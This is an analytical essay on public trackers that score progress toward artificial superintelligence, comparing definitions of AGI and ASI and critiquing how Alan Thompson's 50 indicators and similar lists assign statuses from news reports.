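# Checklists for judging progress toward artificial superintelligence: what they measure and how scores are assigned

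## What the trackers are and what they mean by superintelligence

A superintelligence tracker is a public web page that scores how far AI has come toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly AI beyond human level, and its maker updates the score over time. A few similar pages score progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level across most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularize the other term. Neither term has a settled meaning, and writers put both thresholds in very different places, which matters when a tracker reports progress as a percentage.

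Most trackers have the same parts. An item is one milestone or criterion on the list, such as a company run by AI reaching a valuation of a billion dollars. The maker grades each item with a number or a status, such as "not achieved" or "achieved". Some makers combine these grades into a headline score. The endpoint is the state of AI or of the world that the maker would treat as 100%.

A benchmark, unlike a tracker, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers give to an AI system to see how it does. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 project-sized research tasks from 11 scientific fields. The testers withdraw guidance in stages to see how far an AI agent gets without it. The ASI Benchmark, despite its name, is a tracker. Its makers grade 51 general statements about the state of AI and publish no tasks to run.

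Forecasts differ from trackers. By the test Jeff Caruso (2026) gives in *Frontier Watch*, a forecast needs a definition that people can check, a date, and a consequence for the forecaster if it is wrong. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in late 2025 how accurate the best AI would be on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% accuracy in 2026, a figure anyone can compare with the result. A tracker score of 18% today has no date attached, so nothing that happens next year can show it was wrong.

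### Five trackers

Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI commentator and former chair of Mensa International's committee on gifted families, published a list of 50 indicators in November 2024. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) divides them into three phases: discovery and simulation (21 items), political and economic change (11), and change in the physical world (18). Thompson marks each indicator as not achieved, partially achieved or achieved, and keeps a public log of the events he counts toward each. In his opening letter, he calls the items his favourite upcoming milestones and acknowledges leaving out many others, including animal translation and immortality.

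Thompson also runs an older page, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, which gives progress as a single percentage. Its log lists 20% for August 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By November 2026 the figure was 99%, and Thompson was holding back the last point until a robot could do fine, multi-step assembly, such as putting together flat-pack furniture. In 2023 several readers treated the countdown as a forecast and fitted curves to it. Their fits put 100% at January 2025, July 2025, July 2026 and October 2026, all of which have passed.

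The ASI Benchmark sorts its 51 metrics into ten domains and uses four statuses: achieved, in progress, emerging and distant. It gives each domain a percentage, from 94% for core cognitive abilities to 34% for alignment and safety. Its bibliography, *Research Sources & References*, credits an "ASI Benchmark Consortium" but names no individuals, and it gives the work's status as of June 2025.

The AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* lists 18 predictions that its maker drew from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the good that powerful AI could do. Each prediction has a score from 0 to 100, and the headline score is the plain average of all 18, which was 18% on 30 November 2026. The page describes these scores as judgment and "not a measurement".

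Frontier Watch's Singularity Index estimates the fraction of the distance to superintelligence already covered, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the threshold of superintelligence. Its publisher, Q16 PBC, is a public benefit corporation that has no AI model of its own but offers a paid tier of analysis. The Index combines signals of what frontier systems can do with separate expert judgments, and Caruso described its public reading in July 2026 as preliminary. In *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability*, Q16 PBC scheduled the first full cycle of a volunteer panel for October 2026.

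### Where each definition puts the threshold

Thompson defines AGI as AI that performs at the level of an average (median) human, and ASI as AI that performs at the level of an expert human in practically any field. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* describes the median member of the general population as a 30-year-old woman from India who speaks two languages, has an IQ of about 100, and can assemble IKEA furniture but cannot build a house.

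He does not keep to these definitions everywhere. The letter that accompanies the 50 indicators describes ASI as surpassing the brightest and most gifted human minds, which is a much higher bar than expert level. The countdown page gives a "slightly stricter" definition of AGI as a machine that understands the world as well as any human, or better, in practically every field, and that can also act physically. Taken literally, that AGI would be more capable than his ASI, because a machine as good as any human in a field is as good as the field's leading expert. But he scores AGI against the median human. For instance, he justified marking the truthfulness milestone as passed partly by citing research on how often ordinary people lie. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring AGI against a well-educated adult, Thompson objected that expert performance belongs to ASI.

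In 2014, Bostrom defined superintelligence more strictly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Matching even human experts is not enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on AI and national security, uses nearly the same standard, "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". It argues that AGI is a less useful term because AI abilities develop unevenly, so there is no clear point at which AGI has been reached. An AI that cannot fold clothes, for example, might not qualify as AGI but could still be dangerous. Thompson's countdown illustrates this problem, since it remains at 99% until AI can assemble furniture.

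Morris and colleagues avoid a single finish line and build a grid. One axis is performance, in five levels above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than 100% of humans

The other axis is generality, which classes a system as narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. ASI is both Superhuman and general. To be rated at a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. Physical ability adds to generality but isn't required.

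The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so "median" means something quite different here from what it means to Thompson. Most people cannot perform heart surgery, and a machine with no surgical ability would therefore match the median of the whole population. Competent performance in the grid would mean matching the median heart surgeon.

The grid's weak spot is its second axis, which classes systems as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this choice as too crude and proposed five degrees of breadth instead. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must master. Until both are decided, nobody can compute a level for a general system.

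Google DeepMind researchers set a higher standard for ASI in June 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) keeps AGI at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with Competent AGI in the earlier grid, though the two are only roughly equivalent because the grid counts only skilled adults. An ASI must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, the paper imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The paper limits the experts' technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and give it the problem.

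The same report explains why it accepts such rough thresholds. It treats intelligence as a continuum, following the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The top of that scale is an ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer can run and real systems can only approximate. Anyone who wants a usable 100% therefore has to choose a lower point by judgment.

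In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale for AI progress, which Goldman (2024) describes in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. The levels are conversational chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that does the work of a whole organization. As Goldman pointed out, neither AGI nor ASI is one of the levels. Elsewhere, OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and it has described ASI as more intelligent than all humans put together. It did not say where either would fall on the scale.

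One further definition is worth having because it comes with a formula. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts test tasks into families and compares the AI with a group of human experts in each. For a family $F_i$ the margin is

$$m(F_i) = \frac{q_A(F_i) - q_H(F_i)}{\sigma_\Delta(F_i)}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the AI's work and of the experts' work. The denominator is the standard error of the difference: the spread of the task-by-task differences, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A family counts as superhuman if the margin reaches a set value, such as 2. The share of families that pass is the coverage, and superintelligence requires a lead in all of them, along with sustained self-improvement and some further conditions.

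### An AI that matches specialists and surpasses none

Suppose an AI matches the 90th-percentile professional in every field. It reads scans as well as a strong radiologist and drafts contracts as well as a strong commercial lawyer, but the leading people in both fields would still outperform it.

| Definition | What ASI requires | Verdict on this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson, definition | Expert level in practically any field | ASI |
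| Thompson, opening letter | Surpassing the most gifted minds | Not ASI |
| Bostrom | Greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains | Not ASI |
| Morris and colleagues | Outperforming 100% of humans | Expert AGI, two levels short |
| Genewein and colleagues | Outperforming large groups of experts | Between AGI and ASI |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | A significant lead over experts in every family | Not ASI; coverage about zero |
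| OpenAI's five levels | No such stage | None possible |

Thompson's verdict seems generous compared with the others, but it has some merit. No one is a strong radiologist, lawyer and structural engineer at once, so this AI already has broader expertise than any person. Genewein and colleagues consider exactly this case and grant that the system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it falls below their own threshold.

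A company could also run a million copies of the AI at high speed and let them share what they learn. Together, the copies might outperform a large human organization on many problems, even though each is only a good specialist and none outperforms a leading human. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, so whether this AI falls short of their standard may depend on whether one scores a single copy or the whole group. More copies might add little on problems that need one exceptional insight.

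OpenAI's definition of AGI is no easier to apply. An AI that outperforms 90% of professionals would seem to meet its requirement of outperforming humans at most valuable work. But Morris and colleagues match the definition to their Virtuoso level, which is set at the 99th percentile, so this AI would fall short.

The formula gives the harshest result. If the AI only ties with the experts, the numerator is zero in every family and, apart from a few lucky passes, so is the coverage. Suppose the AI then improves to an average lead of one point in every family, with differences that vary across tasks by a standard deviation of ten points. With 100 tasks per family, the margin is 1 and every family fails, but with 400 tasks the margin is 2 and every family passes. The same AI would go from zero to full coverage only because the testers wrote more tasks. A statistically significant lead can fall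 far short of Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", so a definition can be measurable without capturing what people fear or hope for from superintelligence.

### How the endpoint fixes the score

The AI is the same in every row of that table. A tracker with Thompson's definition as its endpoint would give a score of 100%, and one that counted only fields in which AI clearly beats the experts would give a score of about zero. Further test results could not reconcile the two scores, because the trackers' makers do not disagree about any result. The choice of endpoint therefore determines much of a score before anyone looks at evidence.

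*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, observes that whoever makes a performance claim also chooses the tasks and can widen or narrow the set afterwards. The same objection applies to trackers, since a tracker's maker normally writes the definition, picks the items and awards the statuses.

A tracker's items can also describe a different endpoint from its definition. Thompson's definition of ASI requires only expert-level AI, yet his 50 items include faster-than-light travel and the use of every planet in the solar system, which no human expert can deliver. The AI in the example would meet his definition on its first day, with most of the list unfinished. He also uses a separate rule about benchmark scores, rather than the list, when he calls a particular model an early ASI. The ASI Benchmark has the opposite mismatch. It says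 that an ASI must approach perfection, but many of its items describe modest abilities, such as inferring "basic" mental states or debugging "moderately complex" code. An AI could achieve nearly all of those and remain well short of anything in the table's middle column.

The *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* defines 100% by outcomes in the world rather than by AI capabilities. At 100%, among other things, people would live to about 150 and cancer deaths would have fallen by at least 95%. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can demonstrably do, not on whether it has been deployed, because law, ethics and social acceptance can all delay use. By that standard, the tracker's 18% score reflects hospitals, governments and economies as much as AI. These outcomes are reasonable to track and closer to what most people care about, but the score could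 be low even if AI were very capable.

The Singularity Index has the least precise definition of superintelligence. Caruso concedes that its upper threshold is "not crisply operationalized", so each expert has to decide what superintelligence means before estimating the distance to it. Two experts who agree on what current systems can do may still give different numbers, because one has in mind a universal specialist and the other a machine that outperforms whole research fields. The Index reports the spread of answers along with the median, which is good practice, but some of that spread will come from disagreement about what superintelligence means, and the published figures don't show how much.

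## What the items on the lists measure

Thompson's 50 milestones measure very different things. A mathematician could confirm #5, a resolved conjecture, by checking a proof. Confirming #33 would require counting robots in workplaces, and confirming #50 would require surveying people about how satisfied they are with their lives. Milestone #30 would require national borders to disappear.

Thompson arranges the items in phases. They can also be sorted by what an observer would have to inspect before calling them met. Items that call for inspecting a piece of work or a demonstrated skill measure AI capability and discovery. Items that call for a number of users or machines, or a product on sale, measure deployment. A third group covers laws, markets and governments, and a fourth covers people's health, safety, surroundings and satisfaction. The remaining items are physical feats involving matter,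 energy supplies, devices or journeys that nobody has managed before. An item that names two things is grouped by the first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions of AGI in much the same way, by what each one counts as an achievement, and groups hybrids by their primary unit.

The rule sorts the items on Thompson's list into the groups below. Several items concern brain-machine interfaces (BMIs), devices that connect a brain to a computer.

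| Group | Items | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability or discovery | #1 self-improving hardware; #2 self-optimizing code; #3 a major simulation that convinces most people; #4 a major proof; #5 a major conjecture; #6 a new discovery; #7 a new invention; #14 ability to resolve most physical conditions; #17 a new type of energy discovered | 9 |
| Deployment | #10 AI education for 1 million people; #11 a commercial BMI for enhanced cognition; #15 100 million autonomous surgeries; #16 optimized biology at birth; #33 1 million humanoid robots at work; #34 and #35 1 million and 1 billion in homes; #36 commercial "full dive" virtual reality; #39 autonomous cars as standard; #43 and #44 1 million and 1 billion BMI users | 11 |
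| Economic and political change | #22 and #23 AI-run companies worth $1 billion and $1 trillion; #24 and #25 basic income in a region and a country; #26 optional jobs; #27 traditional economics surpassed; #28 and #29 a region and a country governed by AI; #30 no borders; #32 international governance by AI | 10 |
| Human welfare | #12 one mental health condition resolved; #13 most of them resolved; #31 no crime; #37 no trash; #38 environmental issues resolved; #40 housing optimized; #50 life satisfaction of 10 out of 10 | 7 |
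| Physical feats | #8 a new element; #9 new computing materials; #18 a new type of energy harnessed; #19 a new type of energy storage; #20 an energy surplus; #21 a new type of transport; #41 "telepathy" through BMIs; #42 an IQ of 1,000 through BMIs; #45 a new state of matter; #46 to #48 planets terraformed, colonized and used; #49 faster-than-light travel | 13 |

Only nine items, or 18% of the list, concern what an AI can do or find out. All nine are in Thompson's first phase, with none among the 29 items in the other two phases.

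Another person could classify some of these items differently. #3 also requires that the simulation persuade most of humanity, #14 is close to a welfare item, and #17 could join the physical feats. Moving those three would leave six. Someone who regards new materials, energy storage, vehicles, elements and states of matter as discoveries would instead add #8, #9, #19, #21 and #45 and get 14. With either count, most of the list measures something other than AI ability.

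### A superintelligence with most of the list unmet

AI forecasters encounter the same mixture. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND, separates three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then becomes part of widely used products, and later has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Thompson's capability items belong to the first stage and his deployment items to the second. Most of his economic, political and welfare items come at the third stage or well after it.

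The gaps between stages can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. The 69 years between those dates are a poor measure of how long adoption takes, because the RAND report attributes the difference partly to how the survey worded its questions.

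According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely, because regulators have to approve them, hospitals have to fit them into their routines, and doctors need training. The report also forecasts that self-driving vehicles will still have limited deployment in 2030 because of cultural resistance, missing infrastructure and regulation. Item #15 requires 100 million surgical operations without human help, and item #39 requires a ban on human driving. An AI could be better than any human at surgery and driving for years before either item was met.

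Cost could hold back other items. A billion household robots need factories, metal and buyers, however clever the software is.

Choice matters even more for #28, #29 and #32, which require people to hand over government to AI. A country that used a superintelligence only as an adviser would meet none of the three, even though that might be its wisest course and is what many people who worry about AI would want. Item #40 also depends on choice, because it turns on whether people still want to own houses.

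Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and would face physical limits like anything else. They caution against assuming that it could cure ageing or return the climate and biodiversity to their pre-industrial state. Item #38 calls for roughly the latter. As far as physicists know, nothing can carry matter or information faster than light. If they are right, no intelligence can complete Thompson's list, because doing so would require exceeding that limit.

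Thompson has called several models released in 2026 early ASI systems, but his log marks only items #4 and #5, both about mathematics, as achieved.

Unmet items can still carry information about AI. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. If most diseases remained as hard to treat twenty years after a company announced a superintelligence, people would have good reason to doubt the announcement, though they would have much less reason after only one year.

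### Items that could come true without one

An item can also be met without any progress in AI. #25 is the first country with a universal basic income, or an equivalent, available to everyone. On 26 November 2025, the Marshall Islands began issuing a quarterly payment of $201.92 to every citizen (Johnson, *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*). *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* (Evans, 2026) puts the cost at about $30 million a year for 43,000 citizens. The scheme is unrelated to AI. The money comes from a trust fund under a treaty that gives the United States military access, and the government hopes to ease hardship and slow emigration.

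Thompson's only log entry for #25 is a South Korean official's proposal, from May 2026, to pay citizens a dividend out of the tax revenue from the AI boom. But the item doesn't specify an amount or a duration, so on its plain wording the Marshall Islands met it about a year after Thompson published the list. There are still fair doubts about the Marshallese policy, because the payments are small and may not last. They total about $800 a year, and a resident told Evans that the average person there earns less than $200 a week, so each payment is worth roughly a week's wages. The Lowy Institute reports that the scheme costs more than 8% of the country's GDP and that the International Monetary Fund has warned it could crowd out other spending.

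#8, a new element in the periodic table, could go the same way. The table has gained no element in ten years, according to Oslobođenje's *Hoće li se periodni sistem elemenata ikada dovršiti* (2026), a reprint of a BBC article. But Hunt (2026), in *Beyond oganesson*, describes an international race to make element 119. If one of these laboratories succeeds with its particle accelerator, #8 will be met whether or not AI helped. #45, a new state of matter, has the same weakness. Physicists produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted decades earlier, in 1995 without any help from AI.

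Several deployment items require only ordinary competence and a large market. China had registered more than 28,000 humanoid robots by May 2026, according to an entry in Thompson's log, and Tesla has designed a production line to eventually make a million a year. Robots that sort parcels reliably could satisfy #33 even if none were as capable as a warehouse worker. For #10, a million people taught by AI, the log includes a tutoring program that the education company Brilliant launched for its more than 10 million learners. Whether the program meets the condition of "no human assistance" is arguable, since teachers and other experts wrote the curriculum.

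Item #20, which requires the world's energy production and storage to exceed its consumption, may already be met. People can only consume energy that someone has produced or taken out of storage, so the condition holds as long as any stored fuel is left. Thompson presumably has an age of abundant energy in mind, which is a much harder condition to meet.

### Several items for one quantity

#34 is one million humanoid robots in homes and #35 is one billion. These are two readings of one counter, and the second cannot come true without the first. #43 and #44 do the same for users of brain-machine interfaces.

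The list has eight such pairs, and dropping the easier item of each would leave 42 items. Meeting #5, #13, #18, #23, #25, #29, #35 or #44 also means meeting the easier item just before it. For example, a country with a basic income for all contains regions that have one, and settling a conjecture requires proving something. A single event can therefore satisfy two items. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometrical conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and Thompson logged the result as achieving both #4 and #5.

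Without intermediate steps, the list would show no progress for a very long time before the billion-robot item was met. But these steps are too far apart to show much of the progress between them. If the number of household robots doubled every year, it would take ten years to grow from one million to one billion, and the list would show no change through nearly all of that growth.

A subject also counts for more when the list divides it into more steps. Brain-machine interfaces appear in five items (#11 and #41 to #44), a tenth of the list, although they would make people more capable and might do nothing for AI. Only one item, #6, covers new discoveries in general, and a large share of the log's recent entries fall under it. A popular brain implant could therefore complete three or four items, compared with one for a year of major scientific results across many fields.

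Some items are logically separate, but progress on them would probably be correlated. Thompson notes that item #31, the end of crime, is linked to mental wellness and basic income, which are separate items.

### Words without a threshold

Twelve of the 50 items contain a figure, such as a number of robots or a valuation in dollars. Most of the others depend on words that don't set a clear threshold. "Major" appears in three items, "resolved" in five, and "optimized" in another five, not counting the code self-optimization in #2.

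In #12, the first mental health condition resolved, "resolved" could mean that one patient recovers, that doctors have a treatment that works for nearly everyone, or that the condition disappears from the population. Psychiatrists could argue that the first happened long ago, and the last may never happen.

Thompson has applied the word "major" loosely in item #5, the first major mathematical conjecture resolved. He logged a 2025 test there whose creators described its problems as "very simple, previously unsolved conjectures". He also logged the later disproof of Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture. Only the disproof was marked "achieved", so he evidently has a threshold in mind, but readers have to guess it from the outcomes.

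#27 can be read in opposite directions. It calls for money to "deflate in value", which sounds as if each dollar would buy less. Elsewhere on the page Thompson describes a future in which money has deflated and a loaf of bread costs two cents, so there each dollar buys far more. An observer who took the item literally would look for soaring prices.

A figure does not always help. #42 is a human with a brain-machine interface and the equivalent of an IQ above 1,000. On the usual IQ scale the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so a score of 1,000 lies

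$$\frac{1000 - 100}{15} = 60$$

standard deviations above the average. Test makers build the scale by comparing people with one another, and no group of people contains anyone remotely near that point. #50 has a figure at each end, from 4 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but it names three different surveys as possible measures. In a prompt that Thompson published in May 2025, the starting average was 0.1 out of 10.

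Even the robot and BMI counts need definitions that the list lacks. Thompson's entries for #43 include a beanie that reads brain signals and a three-gram device hidden in the wearer's hair. Reaching a million users would take one successful consumer product if such wearables count, but a million operations if only surgical implants do.

### Lists of abilities

The 51 items in the *ASI Benchmark* are mostly abilities, such as transferring knowledge between related fields or inferring what another agent wants. None depends on sales, legislation or the number of people who use a system. An AI confined to a laboratory could in principle meet nearly all of them, so the list measures AI more directly than Thompson's does.

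The items in the *ASI Benchmark* are vaguer than Thompson's. His million humanoids can be counted once someone has defined "humanoid" and "fully autonomous", but the *ASI Benchmark* has items such as "Robust & Generalized Knowledge Transfer Across Related Domains", with no task, score or comparison group. Items also overlap, and two with different statuses could be read as describing the same ability. One covers explained and possibly verifiable chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer, and is marked "achieved". The other covers the ability to explain some reasoning processes, with chains of thought as the example, and is marked "in progress".

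One item in the list's alignment and safety domain is an AI's own initiative in finding and reducing the existential risks it poses. This depends partly on what the AI tends to do, and a very capable system might not take that initiative. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. Its framework, from Google DeepMind, covers only what a system can accomplish, across ten faculties that include perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The paper leaves willingness to take risks and agreement with human values to separate tests of a system's propensities. It also recommends separate tests of how a system performs in the actual workflow where someone plans to use it.

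For each faculty they name, Burnell and colleagues propose a range of unpublished tasks, which a sample of adults would take under the same conditions as the AI. They concede that good tests are still missing for learning, attention, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Several *ASI Benchmark* items fall in these areas, so the evidence for their statuses is especially weak.

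*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns against confusing capability with productivity, welfare or social value, since a system can exceed human performance in a field without bringing proportional benefits. The *ASI Benchmark*'s main list covers only abilities, so it gives little evidence of whether AI is improving lives. Its makers also keep a second list of 16 principles, which they describe as focused on outcomes, but it includes abilities such as long-term memory.

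### Counting computing power and parameters

Singularity Tracker's *ASI Progress Dashboard* gives most of its space at the top to what goes into AI. Its three main figures are:

- Computing power available for AI training: 3.2 exaflops, or 3.2 billion billion calculations a second
- Size of the largest model: 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts
- Average benchmark score: 66.7%

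Two of the three are inputs. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that such figures attract policymakers because chips are easier to observe than intelligence, but they call input thresholds crude because the same inputs can produce different capabilities. Companies also often keep the relevant numbers secret, and a threshold gives them a reason to stay just below it.

The problem gets worse as methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, that spending on it grows by a factor of about 2.5, and that more efficient algorithms contribute another factor of 3. A count of computing power includes only the first two. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after three years a developer can get the same result with one twenty-seventh of the computing power. The dashboard could show no change in that time while AI improved a great deal.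 Parameter counts have the same flaw, since a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one. The dashboard's milestones include a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is credited there with "efficiency gains".

More input does not guarantee a useful product either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as much as expected for its scale.

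The dashboard's figures also look unreliable. About 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, can deliver 3.2 exaflops at a precision common in training, and the largest AI data centers hold many times that number of chips. The "average" benchmark score of 66.7% is identical to the model Grok 4's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI, listed further down the page, so it appears to be based on that one result.

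### "Just one lens"

Thompson anticipated some of these complaints. His opening letter calls the list "just one lens" on the milestones of superintelligence and says that it is not exhaustive, that people will probably check off the items in a different order, and that new items he cannot yet imagine will appear.

This is a good defence for a collection of things to look forward to. A basic income and a new state of matter can both be interesting even if they can't be measured on the same scale, and their order hardly matters. There is also a case for including items from outside the laboratory. Morris and colleagues want tests of AGI to use real-world tasks that people value, as VentureBeat noted in its account of their paper, and people would certainly notice Thompson's items.

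The defence is weaker when someone uses the list to judge how close superintelligence is, because an open list has no fixed total. If Thompson had added ten more scientific discoveries and left out the planets, the same AI would have completed a different share of the list.

He also predicts in the letter that "technology won't be the limiting factor" and expects leaders to resist the changes. He may well be right about basic income, borders and bans on driving, but if so, those items mostly measure how fast institutions act. Technology does limit terraforming a planet and travelling faster than light, if physics allows them at all.

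## How Thompson's list turns news into a status

In May 2026 Thompson logged a report that a company called Andon Labs had put an AI agent named Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona dealt with the permits, opened accounts with suppliers, interviewed applicants by phone and managed the human baristas over Slack. Thompson wrote a dated entry of a few sentences with links and attached it to two items: #22, an AI-run company worth $1 billion, and #26, jobs becoming optional for practically everyone. He marked both orange, which on his list means "partially achieved".

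The café took in about $5,700 in its first two weeks, or roughly $150,000 a year at that rate, which is far from a billion-dollar valuation. It was presumably linked to #26 because an AI did the manager's job, although the café also hired people.

For most entries, Thompson finds a report, picks the items it bears on, writes a dated summary and colours each item either orange or green, which means "achieved". According to Thompson (2026), he does this about once a week in his newsletter, *The Memo*. He has to judge whether the report is relevant to an item and whether it is enough to complete it. He also has to decide how little counts as partial progress and which kinds of event he no longer needs to record. A reader could agree with some of these judgments and disagree with others.

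### What the log adds up to

By 14 November 2026 the log had 128 entries, all but three of them attached to at least one item. Counting the tags gives this result:

| Phase | Items | Green | Orange | No tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and simulation | 21 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| Political and economic change | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Change in the physical world | 18 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 2 | 36 | 12 |

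The untagged items are #20, #21, #23, #30, #35, #36, #40, #42, #44, #48, #49 and #50. Thompson's headline figure counts only the green items, not the 36 orange ones, so he reports progress as 2/50.

The evidence is spread unevenly. Item #6, the first new discovery, has 49 entries, and item #2, self-optimizing code, has 29. More than half of the log relates to one or both of these items. But 16 of the 36 orange items have only one entry each, so the status of each depends on a single decision about a single report.

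### Which items a report bears on

Thompson links news to checklist items even when the connection is loose. In October 2026 he logged two planet candidates that amateurs had found with Anthropic's Claude models, and tagged both to #47, the first colonized planet, although they are about 116 and 218 light-years away. He tagged a new coolant from Microsoft to #8, a new element in the periodic table, although a coolant is made of existing elements. He also counts job cuts at Microsoft and Meta toward #26, which is about people no longer needing jobs rather than losing them.

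One entry concerns researchers who used language models to find flaws that might void German regulations. They warned that cheap legal reasoning could endanger today's legal systems. Thompson tagged their study to #28 and #29, a region and a country governed by AI. He may have reasoned that an AI must be good at law before it can govern, but a reader could just as easily take the study as a reason governments will resist.

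Thompson's own choice of items varies a little. In his 24 May newsletter, he listed the Stockholm café only under #22 and an AI system that helps judges in Shenzhen only under #28. In the log, the café also counts toward #26 and the Shenzhen system toward #29. The newsletter may simply be shorter, but the same report can reasonably go under one item or two.

The list also leaves out some events that seem to fit its items. The Marshall Islands' basic income is missing from #25. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in American cities for years, yet the only entry for #39, autonomous cars as standard, is a test in which language models steered a Toyota around cones. The one model that finished took 5 minutes 22 seconds to cover 134.7 metres, about 1.5 kilometres an hour, with a person ready to brake.

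Thompson doesn't consistently prefer general-purpose AI, though such a preference would explain the missing taxis, since a taxi's software only drives. His oldest entry, from July 2022, is about an Nvidia chip with nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits, and he counts it toward #1, self-improving hardware. He counts another, from January 2025, toward #9, new computing materials. It is about MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposed a material which a laboratory then made. Both are orange, even though he notes on each that it is an example of "Narrow Superintelligence only" and that genuine ASI must be general.

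This is defensible because nothing in the wording of #1 or #9 requires a general system, so a specialized tool can bring the milestone closer even if it is weak evidence of how close ASI is. But Thompson presents the list as a record of ASI's arrival, and the colour doesn't distinguish progress on a milestone from evidence that ASI is near. Later entries about specialized systems, such as a Google DeepMind model that designs enzymes, have no such note. Deleting the two early entries would not change any status today, because #1 has three other entries and #9 has four.

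### When a result is enough for green

#4, the first major mathematical proof, and #5, the first major conjecture resolved, both turned green on 20 May 2026. That day OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if someone places $n$ points on a flat surface. A square grid of the right scale gives somewhat more than $n$ pairs, and mathematicians long believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. More exactly, they expected that for every fixed $\delta > 0$ the number of pairs would stay below

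$$n^{1+\delta}$$

once $n$ was large enough. The model constructed an infinite family of arrangements that reach this number for one fixed $\delta$. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works. The exponent is only slightly above 1, but any fixed positive $\delta$ is enough to refute the conjecture.

Thompson announced the change of status the same day. He explained in *First ASI indicators achieved (#4 & #5 mathematics)* (Thompson, 2026) that a general language model had found a new proof and settled a major long-standing problem.

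Before then, 20 entries had cited #4, #5 or both, starting in March 2025, and Thompson had left every one at partial. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that a Claude model had solved an open problem Knuth had posed. In December 2025 GPT-5 found and proved a new result in enumerative geometry without hints, and a computer checked the proof. Since the GPT-5 result was both autonomous and verified but still marked partial, Thompson seems to have based the status on the importance of the problem.

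Mathematicians gave Thompson good support on that point. Nine published a shorter, human-verified version of the argument, with their reflections on it, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). One of the verifying mathematicians called the unit distance problem "arguably the best known problem in Discrete Geometry", according to *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An AI just knocked over a famous geometry problem!*, Spencer quotes Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, as saying that no earlier AI-generated proof "has come close to that". Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) also distinguishes the problem from the thousands of others Erdős posed because it is easy to explain and mathematically deep.

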